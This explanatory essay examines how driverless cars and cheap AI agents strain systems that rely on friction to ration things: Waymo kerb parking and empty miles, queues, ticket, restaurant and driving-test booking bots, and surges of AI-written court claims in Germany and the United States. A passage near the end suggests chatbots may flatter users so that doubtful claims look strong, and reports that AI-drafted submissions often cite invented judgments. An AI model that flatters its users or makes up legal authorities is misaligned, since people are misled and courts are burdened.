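Nobody has yet tested the forecast on privately owned cars, and the evidence so far comes from a taxi fleet. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, provides all paid driverless rides in California, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

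In December 2025 Kyle Grochmal, a San Francisco resident, saw an empty Waymo in a one-hour parking space on York Street, in the Mission District. It stayed for at least 20 minutes, and another Waymo took the same space within an hour after it left. Grochmal had been noticing this for about six months, according to the San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymos Are Now Coming For Your Coveted San Francisco Parking Spots*. The cars were waiting between fares and obeying the one-hour and two-hour limits, according to SFist (2025).

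Neither car came close to its limit. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars waited an average of about 18 minutes between rides by the end of 2025, so a two-hour limit seldom forces a busy robotaxi to move. A fleet can also get round the limit by sending another car when one leaves, because the limit applies to each car separately. Human drivers for ride-hailing apps already made short stops. *Waymo Speaks* (Fleisher, 2026) cites a county study that found they parked for an average of 10 minutes between rides in San Francisco.

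In Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport, a resident named Chuck Hudson counted six to twelve visits a day by Waymos outside his house, some at one or two in the morning. Hayes (2026), in *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, reports that the local councilmember, Traci Park, said the practice broke city law, which would distinguish it from York Street. Another neighbour didn't mind because the cars were usually "in and out". Waymo agreed to stop its cars from waiting in Westchester. Hudson later told FOX 11 that they were parking a few blocks away.

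Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, says the company limits itself to one waiting car per side of a block and avoids using the same space repeatedly. Fleisher adds that Waymo pays for every empty mile, which gives it a reason to park rather than drive around. It also has little reason to look for traffic jams, because a taxi stuck in one can't reach its next passenger. A private car waiting eight hours for its owner loses nothing by sitting in traffic, so robotaxis are a poor test of the most alarming part of Millard-Ball's forecast.

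Even so, robotaxis spend much of their waiting time driving. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, a summary of research by a New York campaign group and Hunter College, estimates that California's robotaxis are parked for 58% of their waiting time. A reader's comment under Brennan's essay *The Pauking Edition* puts the share at 53%, down from 80%, based on data Waymo reports to the state.

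### Tickets and empty miles

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Waymo's Bay Area fleet also grew, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

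These tickets provide little evidence about time limits. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* reports that the most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Other common offences were parking in prohibited zones, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Three locations accounted for 1,234 tickets, which suggests trouble at popular pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that it incurs most of its violations after dropping off a rider. Tickets also can't be used to measure how often cars get round the two-hour limit, because a car that moves on time doesn't get one.

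Waymo's cars carried a passenger for about 54% of the 86 million miles they drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025, according to Abdelhalim's analysis. The share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. The empty miles are easy to misread because they include driving to pick up people who have already booked. The news article *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* describes a similar analysis by Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley, in which 44% of miles were empty and two-thirds of those came before a customer was assigned. So the cars drove about 29% of their miles while waiting for a booking. Some of that driving takes cars to places where Waymo expects demand, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it is done to avoid parking charges.

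Ordinary ride-hailing isn't much better. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that its drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. A parked car adds no miles, so if Waymo parked more, its share of empty miles would fall, but residents would find fewer free spaces.

### Whose space is it?

The robotaxi on York Street stayed for twenty minutes where the sign allowed an hour. Any driver could have taken the space before it arrived or after it left, and it would be odd to ban a robotaxi from a space that other cars may use. Parking also means that robotaxis don't have to drive around between rides. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine, in a study funded by Waymo, simulated about 1,700 robotaxis in San Francisco and found that making them circle added more than 200,000 kilometres of driving a day, or nearly 120 for each car. Fleisher cites the same research to argue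 that a space used by robotaxis could bring local shops eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as one used to store private cars.

Chris Kucera, a transport advocate, objects in Streetsblog San Francisco's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) to using a ban on waiting at the kerb as the comparison, because San Francisco has no such ban. Kucera adds that an empty car may be outside a shop only because that was the nearest available space, whereas the owner of a parked private car might come in and buy something. Kucera's larger complaint is that residents pay for the street while one of the world's most valuable companies uses it for free.

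This second view is fairly strong on a crowded street. A city could offer free parking to everyone because few people would bother to use it all day. At 86% occupancy, a block with 20 spaces has about three empty. If a waiting robotaxi takes one of them and another replaces it whenever it leaves, nobody else can use that space all day, even though each car has kept to the limit. On a half-empty street, the same behaviour doesn't make it harder for residents to park.

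The purpose of the limit also matters. A robotaxi provides more turnover than most shoppers do, which helps if the city wanted turnover, but it takes up space if the city wanted to leave room for residents and their visitors. The private commuter car in Millard-Ball's model is a much clearer case, because its owner is the kind of all-day parker the limit was meant to keep out. Grochmal also asked whether people from Palo Alto would have their cars drop them off in San Francisco and then hunt for free parking all day.

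### Charging for time and distance

Millard-Ball's first recommendation is to abolish free street parking, including free two-hour periods, and charge enough to keep some spaces available. That would deal with cars that move every two hours, but not with cars that cruise or go home. Cheap car parks on the edge of the centre would not solve the problem either. Many airports opened free waiting areas after mobile phones made it easy for drivers to circle the terminals until a passenger called. Similar car parks in a city would have to cost no more than $0.48 an hour to compete with cruising, and they would make driving downtown even cheaper. A ban on cruising would be hard to enforce, because an empty car circling the block looks much like one on an errand.

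The study therefore proposes two charges, one for the time a car occupies the street, whether parked or moving, and one for the distance it drives or the energy it uses. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 an hour on cruising makes the two cost the same. A distance charge alone would hardly affect a car that crawls. At 50 cents a kilometre, it would add only $1 an hour for a car moving at 2 kilometres an hour, but about $18 to the average round trip home. Millard-Ball also suggests a surcharge on empty cars.

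Fines are a weak substitute for pricing. Waymo's tickets have averaged about $115, and Millard-Ball told Brennan that "ticketing is a signal of failure", since a good price would leave drivers with no reason to break the rule. To collect such a price, Streetsblog San Francisco's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* proposes cameras that recognise every vehicle at the kerb, with or without a driver, and bill it automatically. After Sacramento's airport installed such cameras with automated enforcement, the share of vehicles staying too long at the kerb fell from 40% to 11%.

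No city appears to have rewritten its time limits because of driverless cars. The Los Angeles case was an agreement with one company about one neighbourhood. California's regulators, not San Francisco, decide the size of Waymo's fleet and where it drives, but the city controls its own parking rules. Its transport agency, SFMTA, still creates two-hour zones that exempt permit holders. In June 2026 the agency's board considered extending a different scheme, which charges visitors but not permit holders, throughout the Hayes Valley permit area. The scheme isn't aimed at driverless cars, but it would remove the free hours that they could exploit.

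New York set up an Office of Curb Management in 2026 and is considering meters, residential permits and prices that vary with demand. The city already has a congestion charge, but the owner of a private car pays it once a day to enter the zone, however long the car drives around there.

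## Queues, bookings and software that waits

If a theatre gives away tickets, the queue grows until the next person to arrive would rather go home, so nobody has to decide how long it should be. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, turned this observation into an economic theory. Alderman (1987), in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*, estimated a model of a market in which the price is fixed and the waiting time rises until demand matches supply.

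Take the earlier example of 1,000 people and 250 claims, but with free tickets instead of claims, and suppose that everyone values an hour of their time at $20. A wait of w hours is then a friction of 20w dollars, and the earlier formula, 1,000 − 5c, becomes

number of people willing to wait = 1,000 − 100w.

The number of people who want to join the line equals 250 when the wait is seven and a half hours. If the wait were six hours, 400 people would want to join, and the keenest would come earlier to be sure of a ticket, making the wait longer again. If the theatre charges $50, the wait falls to five hours, because the last person to join will still give up $150 in money and time combined. The theatre then collects $12,500, and the people in line save time worth the same amount.

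The economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman analysed lines like this in 1982 as auctions in which people bid by choosing when to arrive. Economists still study these "waiting-line auctions". For example, *Cued to Queue* (Hirsch and Tang, 2025) examines the information people have about the line.

### When waiting costs nothing

Now suppose software can wait for one cent an hour. The wait would still have to cost $150 to reduce the number of people to 250, so it would have to last 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. The performance would be over long before then. Almost all of the 1,000 people would send software, so the 250 tickets would have to be allocated on some basis other than patience.

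*Rationing By Racing*, an essay on Barzel's theory, argues that when money can't allocate something, another mechanism will emerge. If tickets go on sale at a fixed moment and waiting can't allocate them either, that mechanism is a race. The winners are the people with the fastest software, the best luck or the most attempts.

Resellers are attracted because attempts take little effort. If every attempt has the same chance of success and each of the 1,000 people makes one, a reseller who makes another 1,000 will get about half the tickets. Since 250 people value a ticket at $150 or more, tickets will sell for about $150, and the reseller's 125 will bring in $18,750. A second reseller can then take half of all the tickets by making 2,000 attempts, and the first has to make more to keep up.

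If everyone who wins a ticket can sell it, the tickets end up with the same 250 people who would have stood in line. Resale has the same effect as the $150 fee in the earlier example, except that the sellers, rather than the theatre, get the money. If the theatre made its tickets free so that poorer people could come, it would have failed in that aim.

### People who stand in line for money

People have long paid others to wait for them. The philosopher Michael Sandel describes several cases in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). Lobbyists who want seats at congressional hearings in Washington pay companies that hire people, some of them homeless, to stand in line, sometimes overnight. In New York, people have charged as much as $125 to queue for a free ticket to the Public Theater's Shakespeare performances in Central Park.

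The economic defence of paying someone to stand in line is that both sides gain. The lobbyist would rather have the hours than the money, and the person in line would rather have the money. The people behind them are no worse off if the lobbyist would otherwise have come in person. If the lobbyist would otherwise have stayed away, the line is one person longer and somebody near the end misses out.

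Sandel's first objection is that line-standing is unfair, because people who can't afford a line-stander lose their chance of a seat. Paying more for a seat doesn't prove that someone wants it more, since what people pay also depends on how much money they have. Sandel grants that queues favour people with time to spare. His second objection is that selling some things corrupts them. A free play is a gift from the city to its people, and a hearing is part of representative government, so treating seats as merchandise degrades both.

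People in lines seem to share some of this reluctance. *A Market for Time* (2003) reports a field experiment that offered randomly chosen customers up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Higher offers made them more likely to agree. Most were willing to wait longer, but only a small minority took the money.

Sandel's two objections largely don't apply to a free personal agent, because nobody has to be rich to use one and nobody sells a place. But it causes a different problem, because it lacks the limits of a human line-stander, who can be in only one line at a time and expects a wage. If line-standers in the ticket example charged $20 an hour, hiring one would cost as much as waiting, and the line would be as long as before. Software works without a wage, so the line stops working even when every user behaves decently.

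Scalping and personal booking therefore need separate treatment. A scalper takes places without intending to use them and resells them for more than the official price. A personal agent looks for one place for a user who intends to turn up. It can still cause trouble if it checks a website thousands of times a day, or books tables at four restaurants so that its user can choose on the night.

### Event tickets

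The US law against ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, makes it illegal to bypass a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce a posted purchase limit or order of purchase. It also bans selling tickets that someone knowingly obtained this way. The first ban applies even if the buyer doesn't intend to resell, so a fan whose agent bypassed such a control to buy a single seat would break the law. An agent that waited its turn in the online queue would not violate this ban, although it might breach the seller's terms.

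The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with the states, did little with it for years and issued its first fines in 2021. According to Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*, three companies that had bought over 150,000 tickets had to pay $3.7 million. That is less than $25 a ticket, so a broker who marked up tickets by more than that could have paid the fine and still made a profit.

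Relix's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Settlement* dates the change to March 2025, when an executive order told the agency to enforce the Act rigorously. Months later the FTC sued Key Investment Group, accusing it of evading purchase limits to buy hundreds of thousands of tickets. The National Consumers League welcomed the case but noted that it was only the second in nearly a decade. A settlement with another broker, Elite Events and Tickets, carries a penalty of more than $10.7 million. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*, the FTC would suspend most of it once the defendants paid $300,000, because they said they couldn't afford the rest. In testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) listed enforcement of the Act among its priorities. The nominal penalties are getting larger, but they don't measure whether fans find it easier to buy a ticket at its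 original price.

### Restaurant tables

A restaurant reservation is usually free, but one at a popular restaurant can be worth a lot of money. The website Appointment Trader let New Yorkers buy and sell them. New York responded with the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect on 17 February 2025.

The Act is narrower than its name suggests. *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* (Weiss, 2025) explains that it prohibits listing or selling reservations on a website or app without a written agreement with the restaurant, but doesn't otherwise prohibit people from selling them. Restaurants and the booking sites they authorise can charge what they like. Violations add up for each day and each restaurant under *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 391-W* (New York State, 2024), so a site that lists hundreds of restaurants without agreements would soon face large penalties.

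Libertarian Guide's *Restaurant Reservation Markets Are Good. Outlawing Them Is Not* objects that a ban creates no extra seats and only changes how people get them. A ban doesn't add seats, but it may leave fewer of them empty. The Act's sponsor, Senator Nathalia Fernandez, blamed resellers for last-minute cancellations and no-shows. A reseller who can't find a buyer for a free reservation can abandon it at no cost, and the restaurant then loses the table's income for the evening.

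Appointment Trader closed in New York City when the law took effect. By July 2025 it was preparing to return with an AI chat interface, according to Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025). It hoped to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to customers* describes a survey in which almost 15% of recent diners had paid for a reservation. The association represents restaurants and favours laws like New York's.

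An assistant that books a free table in its user's own name isn't selling a reservation, so it seems to fall outside the Act as Weiss describes it. OpenAI's Operator, available to American subscribers from January 2025, could book tables through the website OpenTable, and Google added restaurant booking to its AI search for some subscribers that August. Gemini's Task mode now offers similar help for free. Personal booking agents are therefore widely available, but without good figures on how many bookings people make with them, it is unclear whether their use is common.

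### British driving tests

The best-documented case of software that looks for places on behalf of ordinary people predates these assistants. Learner drivers in Great Britain must pass a practical test run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). The pandemic left a backlog. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), the average waiting time rose from five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. This figure measures how far ahead a learner had to look before at least 10% of appointments were free, not how long people waited.

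The shortage gave rise to two kinds of business. Cancellation checkers used bots to watch for appointments that other learners had given up, then told their customers or moved the customers' bookings. Resellers used learners' licence details to book appointments, then sold the appointments. In a DVSA call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about third-party resellers said they had used one, and some had paid up to £500. These people chose to respond, so the share among all learners may be lower.

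The official fee for a weekday test is £62, but a test costs DVSA about £86 to provide. Even if the fee had covered that cost, the highest resale prices would have been more than £400 above it, so the below-cost fee explains only a little of the resellers' profit. Most of the profit came from the shortage of early appointments.

The race also changed how everyone else behaved. Some learners booked before they had taken a lesson. Others booked wherever they could find an appointment and hoped to move it. Learners with tests at Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived an average of 133 kilometres away. The National Audit Office found that daily requests to the booking site rose from about 10 million to about 50 million in the year to September 2025. DVSA could no longer tell which bookings came from people, or how many people really wanted a test.

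DVSA's first restrictions in 2025 had little visible effect. It limited each learner to 30 swaps, in which two licence holders exchange appointments, and lowered the limit to 10 in July. It also closed 880 business accounts between January and September. Swaps still accounted for 16% of tests during those months, compared with 17% in 2024.

The 2026 changes went much further, according to the government guidance *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*. From 31 March, learners could change an appointment only twice instead of six times, and a swap counted as a change. From 12 May, only the learner could book or manage a test, and learners could no longer use services that search for appointments. From 9 June, they could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the one they had first chosen. Friends and relatives may still help, but only if the learner is with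 them.

Enforcement relies heavily on monitoring after the fact. Learners have to declare that they are the person taking the test, but DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirms that the agency added no further identity checks to online booking. Staff now handle swaps and speak to both learners by phone. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*, an early update, reports that the agency suspended 1,178 licence numbers from online booking and asked Apple and Google to remove some apps.

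DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) gives results for the first four months:

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test centres with a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Weeks until at least 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Median time between booking and test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

People looking for an appointment had more choice, but the typical learner waited two weeks longer between booking and test. DVSA had expected this because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier appointments. By October the median wait was 10.3 weeks.

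It is hard to say how much of the extra choice came from the new rules. DVSA had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners than a year earlier and carried out 197,295 tests in July, 15% more than in the previous July. It credits both the rules and the additional examiners. In May it had told instructors that the rules were about fairness and might not shorten waits overall. The table doesn't measure resale, which the rules were mainly meant to stop.

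Any automated searching breaches the terms, so the rules treat a learner's own agent the same as a reseller's bot. There is a good case for this, because a cancellation checker helps its user by finding an appointment before anyone else does. If every learner had one, most of that advantage would disappear and the searches would overload the website. But checkers may also fill appointments that would otherwise go unused. Learners cancelled 84,901 tests in 2024–25, and DVSA can't tell how many of those slots somebody else took.

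Finding an earlier test without software takes persistence. DVSA's *Driving test appointments* says that most centres have no waiting list and that the agency can't notify learners when an appointment becomes free. It advises them to keep checking, but not too often, because the site may temporarily block them. The new rules have restored the inconvenience that checking software removed, and learners who can look at their phones during the day have an advantage. DVSA plans to let learners who need additional support appoint someone to do this for them.

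### What a fair queue needs

Even before 2026, DVSA allowed only one booking at a time for each licence number. Resellers defeated the purpose of this limit because they could move a booking from one licence number to another and nobody checked who was moving it. A queue can hold each person to one place only if people can't transfer their places.

An instructor who commented on DVSA's update suggested going back to such a queue. Each learner would choose a local centre and move up its list day by day. Once a learner had joined, an agent could not help them get a test sooner. DVSA replied that this would be a significant change that needed careful thought. One difficulty is that people might join long before they were ready, since joining would be free. In October 2025 about 680,000 people had passed the theory test but had no practical test booked, and DVSA expected only around half of them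 ever to book one.

The other option is to allocate appointments by draw. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (2019), Hakimov, Heller and colleagues document scalping of free public appointments, such as visa interviews and passport renewals, in many parts of the world. They propose collecting applications over a fixed period and then assigning the appointments at random, so that applying first brings no advantage. In their laboratory experiments, scalpers made money from a first-come, first-served system when demand was high, but stayed out of the draw.

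A draw also requires checking who is applying. If nobody checked names in the ticket example, the reseller with 1,000 entries would win about 125 of the 250 tickets, as in the race.

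## Applications, claims and complaints that few people used to make

A law that grants a benefit or a right of appeal usually doesn't limit how many people can use it. The office in charge has to deal with everyone who qualifies and applies. It copes with limited staff and money because many people who qualify never apply.

### How low take-up gets into a budget

Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 60% of them claim it, so the benefit costs £60 million. The finance ministry plans for about £60 million again the next year, because if it set aside £100 million in case everyone claimed, £40 million would probably go unused. Like the British benefit budgets described earlier, this plan depends on the other 40,000 people not claiming.

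Many services also run close to capacity, as Schmitz and colleagues note, because money is short or because the law requires them to keep overheads down. How hard a change in behaviour hits such an office depends on how rare claiming used to be:

percentage rise in claims = rise in take-up ÷ old take-up.

Procedures that hardly anyone used are the easiest to overwhelm. If take-up of a benefit rises from 60% to 75%, spending on it rises by a quarter. But if the share of refused applicants who appeal rises from 2% to 4%, the appeals office has twice as much work.

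The social court in Duisburg hears disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance in part of western Germany. New cases fell from 12,051 in 2020 to 9,570 in 2024, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Over the same period, the number of full-time equivalent judges fell from 33.3 to 31.3. In 2025 cases rose by 13% while the number of judges fell again, to 29.4. Each judge therefore received 21% more new cases than the year before, and about a third of that increase came from having fewer judges.

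Courts in general depend on people not suing. Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that people never pursue most of their legal claims because getting to court is too hard. AI could let people pursue many more of these claims, but Arbel warns that courts might then deliver worse justice to everyone.

### A council tax appeal for 12p

Council tax is a British local tax on homes, and the amount depends on the band each home is in. Tom Loosemore, the consultant who believes many public services rely on friction, describes in Computer Weekly how he asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, whether his house's band was fair compared with his neighbours'. It immediately told him that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps, but he stopped it there.

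Loosemore believes that if he had let the agent continue, it would have looked up the floor areas of his neighbours' homes in official energy-certificate data, measured their extensions on Ordnance Survey maps, downloaded past sale prices from the Land Registry and searched property websites for the number of bedrooms. It would then have worked out how best to appeal to the Valuation Office Agency, written a better letter than he could have, and sent it. He estimates that this would have taken him one click and cost about 12p.

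The agent only compared the bands, so the 12p is an estimate for a job it never finished. The comparison does not prove that Loosemore's band was wrong, because his house might be bigger. The remaining steps would have checked this, and he accepts that he might have lost. But those steps are ordinary desk research and letter-writing, which an agent could plausibly do.

An appeal is worth making if the chance of winning, multiplied by the gain, is more than the cost. Suppose winning would save £200 and most people would pay £60 to avoid the paperwork. They would appeal only if their chance of winning was more than 30%. If an AI agent does the paperwork for 12p, a chance of one in 1,600 is enough.

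Suppose 1,000 households have chances of winning spread evenly from zero to 100%. If they have to do the paperwork themselves, 700 appeal and 455 win. If the agent does it, practically all 1,000 appeal and 500 win. The success rate drops from 65% to 50%, but 45 more households get a reduction they were entitled to. The agency also has to reject 255 more appeals. Someone could accurately describe this result as either a victory for fairness or a flood of weak claims.

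The newcomers would do better than this if the paperwork had mainly deterred people who read poorly, rather than people with weak cases.

Claims-management firms were removing this kind of friction before AI agents existed. They use templates to file claims in bulk, for instance for delayed flights or personal injuries, and keep a share of the payout. Schmitz and colleagues consider them the most prominent precedent for what agents might do. In the Netherlands, intermediaries have lodged objections to municipal property valuations, a case similar to Loosemore's appeal. A reform has since stopped them from collecting fees on some types of request.

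A firm that gets paid only when it wins has a reason to turn away hopeless cases. If it keeps a quarter of a £200 saving and spends £10 on each case, it needs a 20% chance of success to break even. A homeowner whose agent costs 12p can break even with a much lower chance of success.

### Looking for floods in 12 countries

Loosemore took the term "agentic flooding" from Chris Schmitz, whose study with Hammond and Chan is the widest search for it so far. Their definition covers surges in the number or complexity of requests. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search, so the definition includes complaints that people have a chatbot write and then submit by hand.

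The researchers chose 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to transport licences. For each combination, a language model suggested services that agents might be flooding, which produced 2,288 candidates. Schmitz removed a few, then language models searched the web for evidence on each remaining candidate and criticised their findings, for up to five rounds, before Schmitz made the final decision.

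The dataset includes a case only if AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in 25 met all three conditions, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. The third condition excluded the most candidates.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Nineteen cases came from courts and legal services, 10 from complaints to regulators, and nine from benefits. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Most of the people making the requests seemed to be acting in good faith. The exceptions include Brazilians who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and people in the United States who ran organised campaigns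 to have voters struck off the rolls.

In 87% of cases, the cause was easily produced text that sounded legally competent, not agents working through government websites on their own. The figure may be this high partly because officials can notice a forty-page complaint in a chatbot's style but can't tell from a tax form whether an agent filled it in.

The study can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. It includes only positive cases, and its third condition excludes surges that nobody has explained but allows ones that people have explained wrongly. Only 25 of the cases have volume figures, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

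Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials read the same news, and those whose service has a backlog may prefer to blame a new technology rather than the service's management. The dataset is more useful as a list of places to investigate than as a measurement.

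### Which services are most exposed

The strain has been moderate so far. The more serious cases were German social court claims, British and South Korean civil claims, and Dutch objections to property valuations. In each, a submission is worth money to the person making it or creates work that the authority must do by law. Each service had also relied on the difficulty of submitting to keep numbers down, and had few formal limits on how much people could submit. Schmitz and colleagues expect other similar services, particularly courts and tax offices, to come under strain next.

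They also suggest that a service that accepts free text of any length is easier to flood than one with short fields, and that a complicated login still stops many agents. A rule of one tax return per person per year limits the number of returns, but not how complicated each one is. A flood does more damage where the budget was set for low take-up or where the law specifies how thoroughly staff must examine each request. Nobody has yet checked whether these factors predict which services run into trouble, but an office can assess most of them now without forecasting how good AI will get.

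Australian freedom-of-information requests show that a claim can create work even when no money is at stake. The federal government considered bringing back fees for these requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opponents called the changes undemocratic. Officials blame AI for the wave, but they aren't a neutral source, because the government has an interest in receiving fewer awkward questions.

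Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings by self-represented people to judges in 2025–26, up 81% from 477 the year before. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

### German social courts

In Duisburg, applications for urgent relief rose by 53% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, while ordinary suits rose by 10%. Someone who can't wait for a full hearing can ask for a provisional decision, which took less than two months on average instead of nearly 14. The applicant has to show that the matter is urgent, but only that the claim is probably justified, whereas an ordinary suit requires near certainty.

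Sozialgericht Duisburg attributes the jump largely to AI. The jump began in the second half of the year, and a striking number of applications came from people without lawyers. They increasingly used free chatbots to write to the court, some because their German was poor and others because few lawyers specialise in this field. Their submissions were often extremely long, and judges regularly found invented judgments or rules in them. Elsewhere in Germany, some submissions have exceeded 4,000 pages.

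It is unclear why urgent applications rose so much more than suits, since a chatbot can write either. Many people may never have heard of the urgent procedure until a chatbot suggested it. If so, the rise came as much from people learning about the procedure as from applications becoming easier to write.

Mixing up the two types of case can exaggerate these figures. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some social courts, but in Duisburg only urgent applications rose by close to that much. Suits across the surrounding state of North Rhine-Westphalia grew by 9.3% in 2025, to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). That was the first rise since 2018, when the courts received 89,384. The courts have handled far more cases before, though not with AI-written submissions.

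The figures for 2026 show a sharper rise. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports data from two claimants' organisations and an association of lawyers on disputes with jobcentres, which pay benefits to people without work or on low earnings. Between January and July, formal objections to jobcentre decisions rose by 31% from a year earlier, suits by about 19% and urgent applications by 125%. The organisations blame the jobcentres, which they say are making much harsher decisions. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, blames AI and warned in an interview (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*) that urgent applications could block the courts.

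Both could be right, and there is no national count to settle it. In May 2026 the German government told parliament that it had no reliable figures showing a recent increase in AI-written submissions (Bundesregierung, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026). By November, state justice ministers were nevertheless asking for measures against such submissions, possibly including a fee, according to taz.

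### American federal courts

The United States has much better data. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For almost twenty years, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 financial year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

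| Self-represented cases | Average before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Entries in the court's log per case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Settled within 180 days, per quarter | About 390 | Over 900 |
| Dismissed by a judge within 180 days, per quarter | About 1,200 | Over 2,500 |

The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the newcomers probably wouldn't have sued otherwise. Some may have dropped their lawyers, but then other clients must have replaced them. A federal case still costs $405 to file unless the court waives the fee. Filings nearly doubled despite the fee, which suggests that the difficulty of writing a complaint had deterred many people who could pay.

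Several details point to AI as the cause. Almost the entire rise came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, where people often represented themselves even before AI and where much of the work is telling a clear story. Self-representation barely changed in patent cases and others that need sustained expertise. In all but six states, more people sued without a lawyer in 2025 than in any year before AI.

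To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019, including complaints written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The archive that supplied the complaints has disproportionately few from self-represented people, so the share among them may be higher.

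Each case also generates more work. The court's log records every motion, response, order and hearing, and by spring 2025 the entries from self-represented cases were 158% above their earlier average in each court. Entries per case rose by 38%, and the growing number of cases accounts for the rest. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before, so either the courts had spare capacity or their staff are working harder.

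Shah and Levy argue that the sudden break, after two decades of stability, would be hard to explain if AI had played no part. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no group without access to compare them with.

### Better-looking complaints that fare worse

In a second study, *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson looks at what happens to complaints that seem to involve AI. Across about 2.8 million filings, the share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3% to 16.9%, almost the same overall rise as in the first study. Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 of these plaintiffs' complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases.

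Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so the increase since then is the useful figure. Among complaints that people wrote freely rather than on a court's standard form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

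These complaints looked more professional, citing a median of 6.0 legal authorities per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in recent complaints with lower scores. But of the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring ones and 53.6% of the others. The high-scoring cases also tended to end earlier, often before the defendant had replied. Outright wins were too rare to compare.

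Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons. Chatbots may be good at legal style but poor at setting out the specific facts that a federal judge needs. Easier drafting may bring in weaker cases. Or chatbots may flatter their users, so that a doubtful claim looks strong to them. The study doesn't show which of these reasons apply, or whether any particular plaintiff would have done better without AI. It also leaves out recent cases that are still going on, which may be stronger.

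The newcomers weren't mainly habitual litigants. In 79% of the high-scoring complaints, the plaintiff's name was new to the sample, compared with 70% of the others. Nor were the newcomers mainly the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fee waived fell from 42% to 36%. That still implies an increase from roughly 1,750 waivers a quarter to 2,300, because there were so many more plaintiffs.

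The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of claim. The self-represented share of Social Security cases, in which people challenge decisions about American disability and retirement benefits, fell by 2.3 percentage points. These plaintiffs have to find a legal error in an existing decision, which is harder than describing what happened to them. The German experience with benefit claims may therefore not be repeated in the US federal courts.

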